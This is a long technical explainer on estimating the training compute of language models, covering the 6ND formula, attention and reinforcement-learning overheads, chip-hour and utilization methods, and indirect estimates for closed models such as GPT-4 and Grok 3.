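Total parameter counts can also put models in the wrong order by training compute. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, lists the training compute of several open models, using active parameters for all of them. Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active, and training it on 17 trillion tokens took 1.3e24 FLOP. Qwen3-8B is a dense model with 8 billion parameters, but it took more compute, 1.7e24 FLOP, because it trained on 36 trillion tokens.

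### The attention term

The formula omits some arithmetic that grows with the length of the text. In attention, the chip compares the token it is processing with other tokens in the context, which is the text the model can use at one time. It then adds up those tokens' numbers, weighted by the results of the comparison. None of these operations involves a parameter, so 6N doesn't include them.

Comparing one token with another takes about 2 × width operations, and adding the other token to the mixture takes the same again. Over the whole context, that makes 4 × width × context length for each layer in the forward pass. The backward pass doubles the forward count, as before, so the full addition for each token is:

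12 × layers × width × context length

With GPT-3's dimensions and its context of 2,048 tokens, attention takes 2.9e10 FLOP per token, about 3% of the 1.05e12 FLOP given by 6N. OpenAI left attention out of its calculation because attention typically took less than 10% of the compute in the models it was comparing. At a context of 131,072 tokens, the same model would need 1.86e12 FLOP per token for attention, more than 6N.

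These figures assume that each token attends to the whole context. Most language models use causal masking, in which each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it, so the average token attends to about half the context. Software that skips the masked half also halves the attention operations, and the 12 in the formula becomes 6. Kaplan et al. and Porian et al. both use 6. Software that computes every comparison and then discards the masked half still performs the full number of operations.

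| Context length | Attention as a share of 6N, full | Attention as a share of 6N, causal |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 3% | 1% |
| 8,192 | 11% | 6% |
| 32,768 | 44% | 22% |
| 131,072 | 177% | 88% |

The table uses GPT-3's dimensions. For other dense models of the standard design, the full share is roughly the context length divided by six times the width, and the causal share is half of that. Narrower models therefore have larger shares at the same context length. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) found that attention reached about 30% of training compute in the smallest of its diffusion models. These models fill in missing words using the text on both sides, so they can't benefit from causal masking. Their attention took about twice as much compute as attention in ordinary language models of the same size.

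Developers can reduce the term further with sparse attention, in which some layers attend to only part of the context. GPT-3 used it in alternate layers, but this saved little because the term was already small. *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022) called the savings negligible for models with more than 100 billion parameters.

Sparse attention saves much more compute in long contexts, as Marin's design shows. The model has 48 layers and a width of 6,144. In three-quarters of the layers, attention reaches back only 2,048 tokens, and in the rest it covers all earlier tokens. The developers started with a context of about 4,000 tokens and extended it to 16,000 and then 65,000. With causal masking, attention adds about 4% to 6N at the shortest length and 25% at the longest. If every layer covered the whole context, attention would add 84% at the longest length.

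Marin's total with attention therefore lies between 2.6e24 and 3.1e24 FLOP, depending on how many tokens the run processed at each context length. An estimator who knows those token counts should average the attention compute per token across the lengths, weighted by the number of tokens at each. For example, a model with GPT-3's dimensions might process 95% of its tokens in contexts of 8,192 and the last 5% in contexts of 131,072. With causal masking, attention would add about 10% to the total, and almost half of that would come from the last 5% of the tokens. Assuming the longest context for the whole run would raise the addition to 88%.

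A 10% correction is small compared with the uncertainty in most published estimates, but a close comparison must still treat attention the same way for both models. The simplest way is to report 6ND and list attention separately.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs a different count because the model generates much of the text it trains on. Generating a token takes one forward pass, or about 2N operations, and training on that token takes the usual 6N. Many developers also keep a frozen copy of the model, called a reference model, to stop the model being trained from drifting too far from it. Running each generated token through a reference model of the same size takes another 2N.

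*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses this arithmetic for GRPO, a method in which the model writes a group of answers to each prompt and the training program compares them. The total is 10N operations for each generated token, or 8N without a reference model. The number of generated tokens is the number of prompts times the number of answers per prompt times the average answer length in tokens. In a mixture-of-experts model, N is again the number of active parameters.

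Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens, then fine-tunes it for three epochs on a million examples of 2,000 tokens each. During reinforcement learning, the model generates 64 answers to each of 500,000 prompts, averaging 10,000 tokens per answer. The developer trains the model once on each of the resulting 320 billion tokens.

| Work | Tokens | Operations per token | FLOP |
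|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2e13 | 6N | 1.2e25 |
| Fine-tuning | 6e9 | 6N | 3.6e21 |
| Generating answers | 3.2e11 | 2N | 6.4e22 |
| Running the reference model | 3.2e11 | 2N | 6.4e22 |
| Training on the answers | 3.2e11 | 6N | 1.92e23 |

Reinforcement learning takes 3.2e23 FLOP in all, or 2.7% of pre-training compute. Fine-tuning takes only 0.03%, too little to affect the total. Generating answers accounts for a fifth of the reinforcement learning compute, and people disagree about whether to count it as training.

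Generation's one-fifth share can become much larger if the developer discards answers, as when every answer to a prompt is correct and comparing them gives the model nothing to learn from. If the developer in the example discarded three-quarters of the answers before running the reference model, generation would still take 6.4e22 FLOP, but the other two steps combined would take only the same amount. Training several times on the same answers reduces generation's share, since each extra pass adds 6N FLOP per token and requires no new answers. If another model grades the answers, each token it reads adds FLOP equal to about twice its active parameters. Long answers also make the attention term larger.

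Model size cancels out of the comparison between reinforcement learning and pre-training compute. At 8N per generated token, the two stages use equal compute when the model generates three-quarters as many tokens as it was pre-trained on. In the example, that would be 15 trillion tokens, 47 times as many as the model generated. This ratio can help test claims about very large reinforcement learning runs, but developers rarely publish the number of tokens generated.

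A few developers have described the scale of post-training in other terms. DeepSeek reported in December 2025 that its post-training budget for DeepSeek-V3.2 was more than 10% of the cost of pre-training. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it said that it had run reinforcement learning at the scale of pre-training. xAI may have meant equal FLOP, or it may have meant the number of chips or the time they ran. Reinforcement learning involves generating text, which usually achieves lower utilization (the share of a chip's peak speed that a job reaches) than pre-training, so equal chip time would mean fewer operations.

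The ambiguity affects the compute record. If xAI meant equal FLOP, about half of Epoch's 5e26 FLOP estimate for Grok 4 would be reinforcement learning, leaving about 2.5e26 for pre-training. If the record counted only pre-training, Grok 4 could rank below Grok 3, depending on how much of Grok 3's 4.6e26 was pre-training.

### Common mistakes

Most errors in using the formula come from the numbers people put into it. D is the number of tokens processed, which can be larger or smaller than the dataset. If a model is trained on a 5-trillion-token dataset three times, D is 15 trillion. Each full pass through the data is called an epoch. Epoch AI's version of the formula multiplies the size of the dataset by the number of epochs. A developer that says it trained a model on 15 trillion tokens has usually included the repeats already, so multiplying by three would give 45 trillion tokens and triple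 the compute estimate.

Developers sometimes train on fewer tokens than they collect. OpenAI collected about 500 billion tokens for GPT-3 but trained on 300 billion, repeating some sources and using less than half of others. Marin's developers gathered 20 trillion tokens of source data and trained on 18 trillion, according to Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*. If a developer publishes the batch size in tokens and the number of training steps, multiplying them gives D, the number of training tokens. Marin's run processed 46.1 million tokens per step, so 18 trillion tokens took about 390,000 steps.

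Other mistakes change the multiplier. Counting each multiply-add as one operation gives 3ND instead of 6ND, and forgetting the backward pass gives 2ND. Including recomputation raises the count. Repeating the whole forward pass adds 2N operations per token, for a total of 8N. The blog guide *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* describes this recomputation as using about 33% more compute to fit a larger model in memory.

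Dividing a published total by N × D helps to find such errors. For GPT-3, N × D is 5.25e22, and the different conventions would give these totals:

| Total divided by N × D | GPT-3's total would be | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.05e23 | Forward pass only |
| 3 | 1.58e23 | One operation per multiply-add |
| 6 | 3.15e23 | Standard count |
| 8 | 4.20e23 | Standard count plus a repeated forward pass |

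For a mixture-of-experts model, the test needs the active parameter count. Dividing Marin's mistaken figure of 5.8e25 by 23 billion and 18 trillion gives 140, far too high for any of these conventions. A result of 7 is harder to explain, because it could come from recomputing only some layers or from including attention over a moderately long context.

Profilers, programs that track the work a model does as it runs, also estimate the number of operations, but Epoch AI found that they can be very inaccurate. They overcount some operations, undercount others, and omit some that their developers never added. If a profiler's total differs from 6ND by a factor of two, the cause is therefore more likely to be a counting convention or a gap in the software than an unusual model.

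## Estimating compute from chips and running time

Some developers keep a model's size and training data secret but announce which chips they trained it on. An outsider can then estimate training compute from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × running time in seconds × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization

The first three inputs give the number of operations the chips could have performed at full speed. Multiplying this by utilization, the share of peak speed that the run achieved, gives the number they actually performed.

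Epoch AI demonstrates the method on ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI announced in 2020. OpenAI wrote that training the largest version took roughly 2,500 V100-days, which could mean 2,500 of Nvidia's V100 chips for one day or 250 of them for ten. With 16-bit numbers, a V100 has a peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP/s. Epoch had no figure for the number format or the utilization, so it assumed 16 bits and 30%:

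2,500 × 86,400 × 125e12 × 0.3 = 8.1e21 FLOP

Someone who assumed 50% utilization would get 1.35e22 FLOP from the same facts.

### Finding the inputs

Technical papers often give the number of chips used in a training run, but news reports tend to give the number at the site, which is an upper limit for any one run. The number in use can also change during training. For example, Nvidia trained its Nemotron-4 340B model on "up to" 6,144 H100 chips, so multiplying 6,144 by the length of the run would overstate the chip-hours.

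Running time is just as easy to misread, because the calendar time between the start and end of a run includes stoppages. A published total of chip-hours replaces both the chip count and the running time, and is usually better than either, as long as the reader knows which stages it covers.

The chip's exact name matters because Nvidia sells several versions of the same design. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its DeepSeek-V3 model on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia modified to comply with regulations. The paper *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports that the H800 has slower 64-bit arithmetic and that its NVLink connections between chips run at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900. Developers don't train language models in 64-bit numbers, so the H100's 16-bit peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s still applies. However, the slower connections reduce utilization. During DeepSeek-V3's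 training, up to 20 of the processing units on each chip handled communication instead of the model's arithmetic.

The speed on a specification sheet can also be too high to use directly. Nvidia lists an 8-bit speed of 20,000 trillion FLOP/s for its GB200 "Superchip", which holds two of the processors that most people would call chips. The figure also appears to assume sparsity, a feature that doubles the speed by skipping multiplications when half of the parameters are zero, and that ordinary training doesn't use. The relevant peak is therefore 5,000 trillion FLOP/s per chip.

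Utilization is the hardest input to find. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or for results from other chips, and outsiders can't see how much. Epoch puts typical utilization in large training runs at 30–50%. Assuming 40% makes the compute estimate 33% too high if the true figure is 30%, and 20% too low if it is 50%. Epoch considers errors of this size small enough to label an estimate "confident" when the other inputs are known.

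### Useful work and repeated work

Developers report utilization in two ways. Model FLOP utilization counts only the operations needed for the model's forward and backward passes. Hardware FLOP utilization also counts recomputation, which repeats calculations to save memory. The result matches 6ND, the count from parameters and tokens, only if the formula uses model FLOP utilization.

If a run repeats the entire forward pass, the chips perform 8 operations per parameter for each token instead of 6, so a model FLOP utilization of 40% corresponds to a hardware FLOP utilization of 53%. Using 53% would make the training compute estimate a third too high, even though the chips did perform the extra operations. If a developer reports only "utilization", readers can't tell which of the two it means. A figure above 50% in an older paper is a reason to check for recomputation.

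Two figures for model FLOP utilization may not be comparable. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (Fan, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) compared Nvidia's training software with a rival program, TorchTitan. The two programs estimate the model's operations differently, partly because they treat causal attention differently, so the paper compared tokens per second instead of utilization.

### Number formats

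A chip's peak speed depends on how many bits it uses to store each number. Fewer bits give less precision but let the chip perform more operations per second. The H100's peak is 989 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit formats and about 1,979 trillion in 8-bit formats. The peak speed of Nvidia's GB200 also doubles from 16 to 8 bits, and doubles again from 8 to 4.

Epoch counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one. A developer that switches to 8 bits could therefore train a model with up to twice the compute on the same chips in the same time. Whether equal counts mean comparable training depends on how much the lower precision reduces accuracy. DeepSeek's engineers tested 8-bit training on models with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, and the relative loss of accuracy stayed below 0.25% compared with 16-bit training. That supports counting the two formats equally, though the evidence comes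 from the developer and from models smaller than DeepSeek-V3.

Developers don't always say which number format they used. Epoch can often guess from the date, since most models before 2019 used 32-bit numbers. MedBERT, a medical language model, was trained for a week on a single V100, but its developers reported neither the number format nor whether they used the chip's faster matrix circuits. Epoch notes that this missing information alone could change the estimate by a factor of four, far more than the usual uncertainty about utilization.

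### DeepSeek-V3 counted both ways

DeepSeek published enough about DeepSeek-V3 to check the hardware method against the operation count. The model has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37e9 × 14.8e12 = 3.3e24 FLOP

Pre-training took 2.664 million of the 2.788 million H800-hours that DeepSeek reported for the whole project. At their 16-bit peak, the chips could have performed 9.5e24 FLOP in that time, so the 6ND operation count implies 35% utilization, which is within Epoch's typical range. Including attention, which 6ND leaves out, would raise the utilization somewhat.

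However, DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8 bits, where the chip's peak speed is twice as high. Utilization relative to that peak was only about 17%. Neither percentage is quite right, because DeepSeek kept some calculations in higher precision. The 8-bit calculations also ran below their theoretical speed. The H800's fast matrix circuits add up 8-bit products with limited precision, so DeepSeek's software had to keep moving partial results to slower circuits for scaling.

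An outsider who knew only the chip-hours and assumed 40% of the 16-bit peak would have estimated 3.8e24 FLOP, 15% above the operation count. Assuming 40% of the 8-bit peak would have given 7.6e24 FLOP, more than twice the count. The assumed utilization and the peak speed must therefore refer to the same format. If the utilization comes from 16-bit runs, multiplying it by the 16-bit peak is safer, even when the developer trained in 8 bits.

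### Utilization on newer chips

Nvidia's measurements on its newer GB300 chip show a similar gap between peak 8-bit speed and actual speed. In November 2026, Fan and colleagues at Nvidia reported training an internal model with 2 trillion parameters, 130 billion of them active, on 12,288 GB300s. They measured 1,060 trillion FLOP/s per chip. This figure excludes recomputation, so it can replace both peak speed and utilization in the formula.

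The stated default format for their benchmarks is MXFP8, an 8-bit format in which small blocks of numbers share a scaling factor. Standard attention ran in 16 bits. If the GB300 has the same peak speeds as the GB200, 1,060 trillion FLOP/s is 21% of the 8-bit peak and 42% of the 16-bit peak. Only the 16-bit percentage falls within the usual 30–50% range, as with DeepSeek-V3.

That pattern may not last. Nvidia also reports 1,648 trillion FLOP/s per GB300 when training DeepSeek-V3 on 256 chips, compared with 606 trillion in earlier results on the GB200. Under the same assumption about peak speeds, utilization of the 8-bit peak rose from 12% to 33%. Since the arithmetic peak didn't change, the gain would have come from better software and perhaps from the GB300's larger memory. A small test cluster is easier to use fully than a large one, so 33% is probably too high for a frontier run.

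At 1,060 trillion FLOP/s each, the 12,288 GB300 chips perform about 1.1e24 FLOP a day. They would need 444 days to reach the 5e26 FLOP that Epoch estimates for Grok 4, while about 55,000 of them would need 100 days. Each GB300 performs as many FLOP/s as about 2.7 H100s running at 40% of their 16-bit peak, so comparing runs by number of chips is misleading when the chips differ.

Fan and colleagues measured speed while the model was training, so a compute estimate based on their figure should still subtract time lost to failures. Speed also depends on sequence length. In a separate test on 512 chips, it fell from 1,258 trillion FLOP/s with sequences of about 8,000 tokens to 883 trillion with sequences of about a million, because attention took up more of the work and ran in the slower 16-bit format. Utilization will therefore be lower during a long-context phase at the end of pre-training.

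### Reinforcement learning takes more time than its FLOP suggest

In pre-training, the text already exists, so the chips can process thousands of tokens at once. In reinforcement learning, the model has to generate its own answers, and it can't start on a token until it has generated the previous one. For each new token, the chips must read the active parameters from memory again, and they perform only two operations per parameter.

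A GB200 chip can read about 8 trillion bytes a second from memory. An 8-bit parameter takes up one byte and is used for two operations each time it is read, so a chip writing a single answer can perform at most 16 trillion FLOP/s, or 0.3% of its 8-bit peak. Writing many answers at once helps because the chip can read each parameter once and use it for all of them. But it would need more than 300 answers in progress before arithmetic, rather than reading from memory, limited its speed, and each answer's stored context takes up memory.

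Communication between chips adds further delays. DeepSeek's engineers calculated that DeepSeek-V3, running on a system with 400-gigabit network links, could generate at most 67 tokens a second per answer under ideal conditions. At that rate, a 10,000-token answer would take two and a half minutes. They call generation speed a critical bottleneck in reinforcement learning.

Low utilization during generation can greatly increase chip time. The developer in the earlier worked example pre-trained a model with 1.2e25 FLOP and used another 3.2e23 FLOP for reinforcement learning, a fifth of it to generate answers. If utilization was 5% during generation and 40% in all other work, generation would take two-thirds of the chip time in reinforcement learning. The whole reinforcement learning stage would take 6.4% as much chip time as pre-training, although it used only 2.7% as many operations.

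Utilization during reinforcement learning averages 17% in this example, so an estimator who applied 40% to the stage's chip-hours would overstate its compute by a factor of 2.4. xAI said that it ran reinforcement learning for Grok 4 at the scale of pre-training. If it was referring to chip time, and its utilization was like that in the example, reinforcement learning added only about 40% to Grok 4's pre-training compute.

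### How Epoch estimated Grok 3

xAI has disclosed neither the number of parameters in Grok 3 nor its training data, so outsiders can't use 6ND and must rely on the hardware and on xAI's comparisons with other models. *Compute-intensive models*, an older public table from Epoch's database, gives 4.64e26 FLOP and 100,000 H100s. Its note bases the estimate on the cluster's training time and on two statements from xAI: that Grok 2 took more compute than GPT-4, and that Grok 3 took around 15 times as much as Grok 2.

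The note doesn't state the training time, but the formula can be solved for it. At 40% of the H100's 16-bit peak:

4.64e26 ÷ (100,000 × 989e12 × 0.4) = 1.17e7 seconds, or 136 days

According to *Some Grok 3 Launch Highlights*, Junge's personal notes on xAI's launch event, pre-training ended in early January 2025. The estimate therefore assumes that all 100,000 chips were working from the second half of August 2024. If xAI started later or added chips to the run gradually, the estimate is too high.

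A run of 136 days on 100,000 chips comes to 326 million chip-hours, but the trade outlet R&D World reported around 200 million. At 40% utilization, the lower figure gives 2.8e26 FLOP. Reaching 4.64e26 FLOP in 200 million H100-hours would take 65% of the 16-bit peak, which is unlikely, or 33% of the 8-bit peak, which would be a strong result for a run of that size in 2024.

xAI's comparisons point in different directions too. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon* reported that pre-training took 10 times as much compute as Grok 2's. Junge wrote down 10 to 15 times. R&D World connected Musk's remark about 15 times to the power of Colossus, xAI's data center, compared with its previous supercomputer. A data center can be 15 times as powerful without its owner using 15 times as much compute on one model.

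Epoch's training compute estimate for Grok 3 is 15.7 times its estimate for Grok 2, which is 2.96e25 FLOP. This ratio doesn't independently confirm xAI's comparison of the two models, because Epoch derived the Grok 2 estimate partly from that comparison.

Reports also differ on the number of chips. *Grok 3 Scales Up* mentions 200,000 H100s, but Tom's Hardware described 200,000 as the size of a later expansion, intended for the next model. The 200,000 figure therefore probably refers to the chips at the site, not those used to pre-train Grok 3.

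By August 2026, Epoch AI had lowered its estimate for Grok 3 to 3.5e26 FLOP on 80,000 chips. At 40% utilization, the training run would take 128 days.

| Evidence | Grok 3's training compute |
|---|---|
| 10 times GPT-4 | At least 2.1e26 |
| 200 million H100-hours at 40% utilization | 2.8e26 |
| 15 times GPT-4 | At least 3.2e26 |
| Epoch's revised entry, 80,000 chips | 3.5e26 |
| Epoch's older entry, 100,000 chips | 4.64e26 |

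The two comparisons with GPT-4 give minimums because xAI said that Grok 2 took more compute than GPT-4. Most of the evidence fits the revised figure better than the older one. The revision also lowers Grok 3's estimated compute from 93% to 70% of Grok 4's, so it looks more likely that Grok 4 used more compute than Grok 3.

Grok 4's total is less certain, which matters if it is used as the record to beat. Epoch AI estimated 246 million H100-hours by scaling up from what it knew about Grok 3. Together with the estimate of 5e26 FLOP, this implies that utilization was 57% of the 16-bit peak. That is surprisingly high, because a run with a lot of reinforcement learning should have lower utilization than usual. At 40%, the same chip-hours would give only 3.5e26 FLOP, which is 30% lower and matches the revised total for Grok 3. xAI may have trained in 8 bits, which would bring utilization down to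 28% of the relevant peak, or one of Epoch's two estimates may be wrong.

### Choosing between the methods

When both methods are possible, counting operations usually gives the better estimate because it doesn't require guessing the utilization. Chip-hours still provide a useful check, because dividing the operation count by the number of operations the chips could have done at peak speed in that time gives an implied utilization, which should be plausible.

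| Model | Operation count | Chip-hours | Implied share of 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1e23 | About 3 million (V100) | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8e25 | About 31 million (H100) | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3e24 | 2.664 million (H800) | 35% |

The chip-hours for GPT-3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B are rounded figures from R&D World. Assuming 40% utilization for GPT-3 would give 5.4e23 FLOP, which is 72% too high. The 30–50% utilization range may therefore be too high for older runs.

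Utilization can't exceed 100%, so if the estimate does, at least one input must be wrong. For example, using DeepSeek-V3's total of 671 billion parameters instead of the active 37 billion would give 6e25 FLOP and a utilization of more than 600%. A result of 60% or 70% is less conclusive, because the developer may have trained in 8 bits or the chip-hours may cover only part of the run.

A very low result usually means that the chips did work that the operation count leaves out, such as repeating steps after a failure or generating answers for reinforcement learning. The operation count and the chip-hours can then both be correct, so the estimator should check which stages the chip-hours cover before changing either.

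When one input is missing, it can be calculated from the operation count. *Compute-intensive models* uses parameters and tokens to estimate that Nemotron-4 340B took 1.8e25 FLOP to train. With that estimate, the chip count and the 41–42% model FLOP utilization that Nvidia reported imply about 84 days of training if all 6,144 chips ran throughout. A published running time of 80 or 90 days would support the estimate, while one of 160 days would suggest that Nvidia used far fewer chips for much of the run or lost a lot of time to stoppages.

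## Estimating compute when the developer discloses little

OpenAI has never disclosed GPT-4's size or the number of chips it used to train the model, and most large developers now withhold such details. Outsiders estimating these models' training compute have to rely on indirect evidence. The strongest kind is usually a developer's own comparison with an earlier model. Press reports about chips and training time come next, and inference from benchmark scores is the weakest.

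### Comparisons with an earlier model

Inflection AI said it trained Inflection-2.5 with 40% of the compute of GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 2.1e25 FLOP, and 40% of that is 8.4e24 FLOP. But Inflection had already reported 1.0e25 FLOP for Inflection-2, which did worse on a range of benchmarks. Epoch assumed that the better model had used at least as much compute and recorded 1.0e25 FLOP for both.

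The comparison can also be reversed. If Inflection-2.5 took at least 1.0e25 FLOP, and that was 40% of GPT-4's compute, then GPT-4 took at least 2.5e25 FLOP. Both calculations are uncertain, because Inflection's staff may have known no more about GPT-4's training than anyone else outside OpenAI, and a better model doesn't necessarily use more compute.

A comparison gives only a ratio, so any error in the compute estimate for the reference model carries over in full. *Compute-intensive models* gives a 90% interval for GPT-4 of 8.2e24 to 4.4e25 FLOP. Even if Inflection's ratio of 40% was exact, the interval for its model would be 3.3e24 to 1.8e25 FLOP.

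Some developers comment on the cost of training rather than the compute used. Anthropic's comments suggest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, from which Epoch AI derived a range of 1.1e25 to 1.0e26 FLOP. Epoch recorded 3.4e25 FLOP, close to the geometric mean of the two ends (the square root of their product). The geometric mean is a better midpoint than the ordinary average, 5.6e25, when an estimate could be wrong by the same factor in either direction. For Mistral Large, Epoch combined the known training cost with the prices of Scaleway, a company that rents out chips, and got 1.1e25 FLOP. If a developer paid less than the list price, this method would underestimate its compute.

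Estimates made by comparing one model with another become less certain with each added comparison. Epoch estimated that Claude 3.5 Sonnet probably used 1e25 to 4e25 FLOP and reasoned that Claude Sonnet 4 may be a scaled-up version of it. It then reasoned that Claude Opus 4, as a larger model, used more compute than 3.5 Sonnet, probably 5e25 to 2e26 FLOP. Epoch recorded 1.5e26 FLOP for Opus 4 and called the figure speculative.

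### Press reports and the GPT-4 estimate

The GPT-4 figure used in so many comparisons comes from secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of the run. *Compute-intensive models* lists 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips. By the hardware formula, that many chips would reach 2.1e25 FLOP in 62 days at 50% utilization or 104 days at 30%.

The database also includes an unconfirmed report that GPT-4 processed 13 trillion tokens. Dividing the compute estimate of 2.1e25 FLOP by 6 × 13 trillion gives about 270 billion active parameters. A leaked parameter count near that figure would support the estimate only if it came from a different source, because one person who leaked the chip details, token count and model size could have given figures that were consistent but all wrong.

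The 90% interval for GPT-4 extends a little more than a factor of two on each side of the estimate. Even at the low end, GPT-4 took at least 25 times as much compute as GPT-3, but its total could still be below the European Union's threshold of 1e25.

Other leaks look more exact than they are. The database lists ByteDance's Doubao-pro at 2.505e25 FLOP, which is 6 × 500 billion parameters × 8.35 trillion tokens. The parameter count comes from a post on the Chinese investor site Xueqiu, and the token count from a claim that ByteDance had about 500 terabytes of data and trained on a tenth of it. Epoch AI called this estimate "high-precision" in its list of models above 1e25 FLOP, apparently because it was calculated from parameters and tokens, but the database labels it "speculative". "Speculative" is the better label because the result can't be more accurate than the inputs.

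### Reading compute back from benchmark scores

When there are no leaks either, an estimator can ask how much compute other developers needed to reach the same test scores. Epoch AI begins by collecting results on many benchmarks, both for the model in question and for models with known training compute, such as Llama 3 and Nemotron-4. For each benchmark, it fits a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises slowly at first, then quickly, and levels off near the maximum score. In its simplest form, the curve is:

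score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

Here x is the logarithm (base 10) of training compute, m is the point at which models get half the answers right, and k is the steepness. Fitting the curve to the known models gives k and m. The estimator can then solve for x and read compute back from a score:

x = m + ln(score / (1 − score)) / k

Each benchmark produces its own estimate, and Epoch takes the median, so that one unusual result has little effect.

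A test that leading models have almost mastered is of little use for estimating their compute, because the curve of score against compute flattens near the top. Mertens and colleagues found that on MMLU-Pro, tenfold compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 2.2. At that rate, going from 50% to 52% corresponds to 26% more compute, but going from 95% to 97% corresponds to nearly five times as much.

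Epoch AI tested the method's accuracy with leave-one-out cross-validation. It removed a model with known compute from the data, refitted the curves and estimated that model's compute. It also removed three Llama 3 models together.

| Model left out | Known compute | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0e24 | 4.6e24 | 4.6 times too high |
| Qwen2 | 3.0e24 | 3.4e24 | 1.1 times too high |
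| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9e24 | 1.5e25 | 1.9 times too high |
| Llama 3.1 405B, alone | 3.8e25 | 2.6e25 | 1.5 times too low |
| Llama 3 family, smallest | 7.2e23 | 3.5e23 | 2.1 times too low |
| Llama 3 family, middle | 6.3e24 | 2.0e25 | 3.2 times too high |
| Llama 3 family, largest | 3.8e25 | 4.6e25 | 1.2 times too high |

The average error is a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0, and five of the seven estimates are too high. The choice of comparison models matters a good deal. The largest Llama model appears twice, and its estimate rises from 2.6e25 to 4.6e25 FLOP when the smaller Llama models are also left out of the fit. All seven tests used open models, only one of which took more than 1e25 FLOP to train, so the error could well be larger for the closed frontier models to which Epoch applied the method.

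Its estimates for those models are suspiciously close, at 3.8e25 FLOP for GPT-4o and 3.6e25 for both Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the Chinese model GLM-4-Plus. The models probably had similar scores, which the curves convert into similar amounts of compute. It is less likely that three developers in two countries chose training runs within 6% of each other.

### Why these estimates tend to run high

The curves show how much compute the comparison models needed. A developer with better algorithms or cleaner data needs less, so the estimate for its model will be too high. Epoch tried to limit this bias by fitting the curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family, because it expected the closed models to be more efficient too. This approach works only for models of about the same age. At the rate of progress that Mertens and colleagues estimated, comparing a late-2024 model with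 early-2023 models could overstate the newer model's compute by a factor of 7.5. For this reason, Epoch gave no benchmark estimate for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro.

Reinforcement learning adds to the bias because it can improve scores with little compute. In the earlier worked example, it took only 2.7% as many operations as pre-training. If that stage raised a model's score from 50% to 69%, an estimator using the MMLU-Pro slope would conclude that training compute had increased tenfold. Distillation and extra compute during use also raise scores, and an estimator can't use the curve to separate those gains from the effect of a larger training run.

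Anyone studying how compute affects performance has to leave out compute estimates inferred from benchmark scores. The estimate of 3.8e25 FLOP for GPT-4o, for example, came from the model's scores, so on a plot of scores against compute it will fall near the curve however much compute OpenAI really used. Every such model makes the relationship look tighter without adding any evidence for it. These estimates also distort studies of algorithmic progress. If OpenAI had found a way to train GPT-4o with half the compute, the estimate would hide the improvement, because it assumes GPT-4o was as efficient as the comparison models. Epoch AI tells users to exclude these entries and records the estimation method in a separate field so that they can.

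Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Google DeepMind announced in December 2023, is harder to classify because Epoch's estimate of 5.0e25 FLOP combines benchmark results with what *Compute-intensive models* calls "guesstimates about the hardware setup". The entry lists 57,000 of Google's TPU v4 chips, is labeled "speculative" and, unlike GPT-4's, has no interval of its own. Because the estimate relies partly on Gemini's benchmark scores, a study of compute and performance should exclude this model too.

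### Inferring a model's size from what it knows

Researchers have also tried to infer parameter counts, the N in 6ND. Ordinary benchmarks are poor evidence of size because newer models score higher at the same size. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) found that scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, rose by about two percentage points a month among open models with equal parameter counts.

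Li's solution is to ask about obscure facts, such as the year a minor museum opened. A model may be able to solve a physics problem by reasoning, but it can't work out that year and has to have stored it. Earlier experiments suggest that models store about 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter.

The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of difficulty. The most common sources are Wikidata, a public database of facts, with 557 questions; GPT-5, which wrote 401; and records of computer science researchers, with 345. Li used six "landmark" models of increasing size to sort the questions. A question belongs to a tier if that tier's landmark model answers it correctly and the next smaller one doesn't, and the top tier holds questions that all six get wrong. After removing 89 questions with ambiguous or wrong answers, Li averaged each model's scores across the tiers and fitted a straight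 line:

score = 0.159 × log10(parameters) + constant

In Li's fitted line, a tenfold increase in parameters adds 15.9 percentage points to a model's score. The line explains 91% of the variation in scores among 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. When Li left out one model at a time, the median error was a factor of 1.48, and 86% of the estimates were within a factor of 3. The 90% interval is a factor of 3.2 in either direction. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%, which gives an estimate of 4.7 trillion parameters, with an interval of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

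Grok allows a rare check of Li's estimates for closed models. The analyst Alan Thompson (2026) quotes xAI's chief executive as saying in November 2025 that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were based on a model with 3 trillion parameters. Li's estimates are 2.1 trillion for Grok 3 and 2.0 trillion for Grok 4. Both are about a third below the quoted figure, which is well inside their intervals. Only two of the models used to fit Li's line have more than about a trillion parameters, so the line has little support at this scale.

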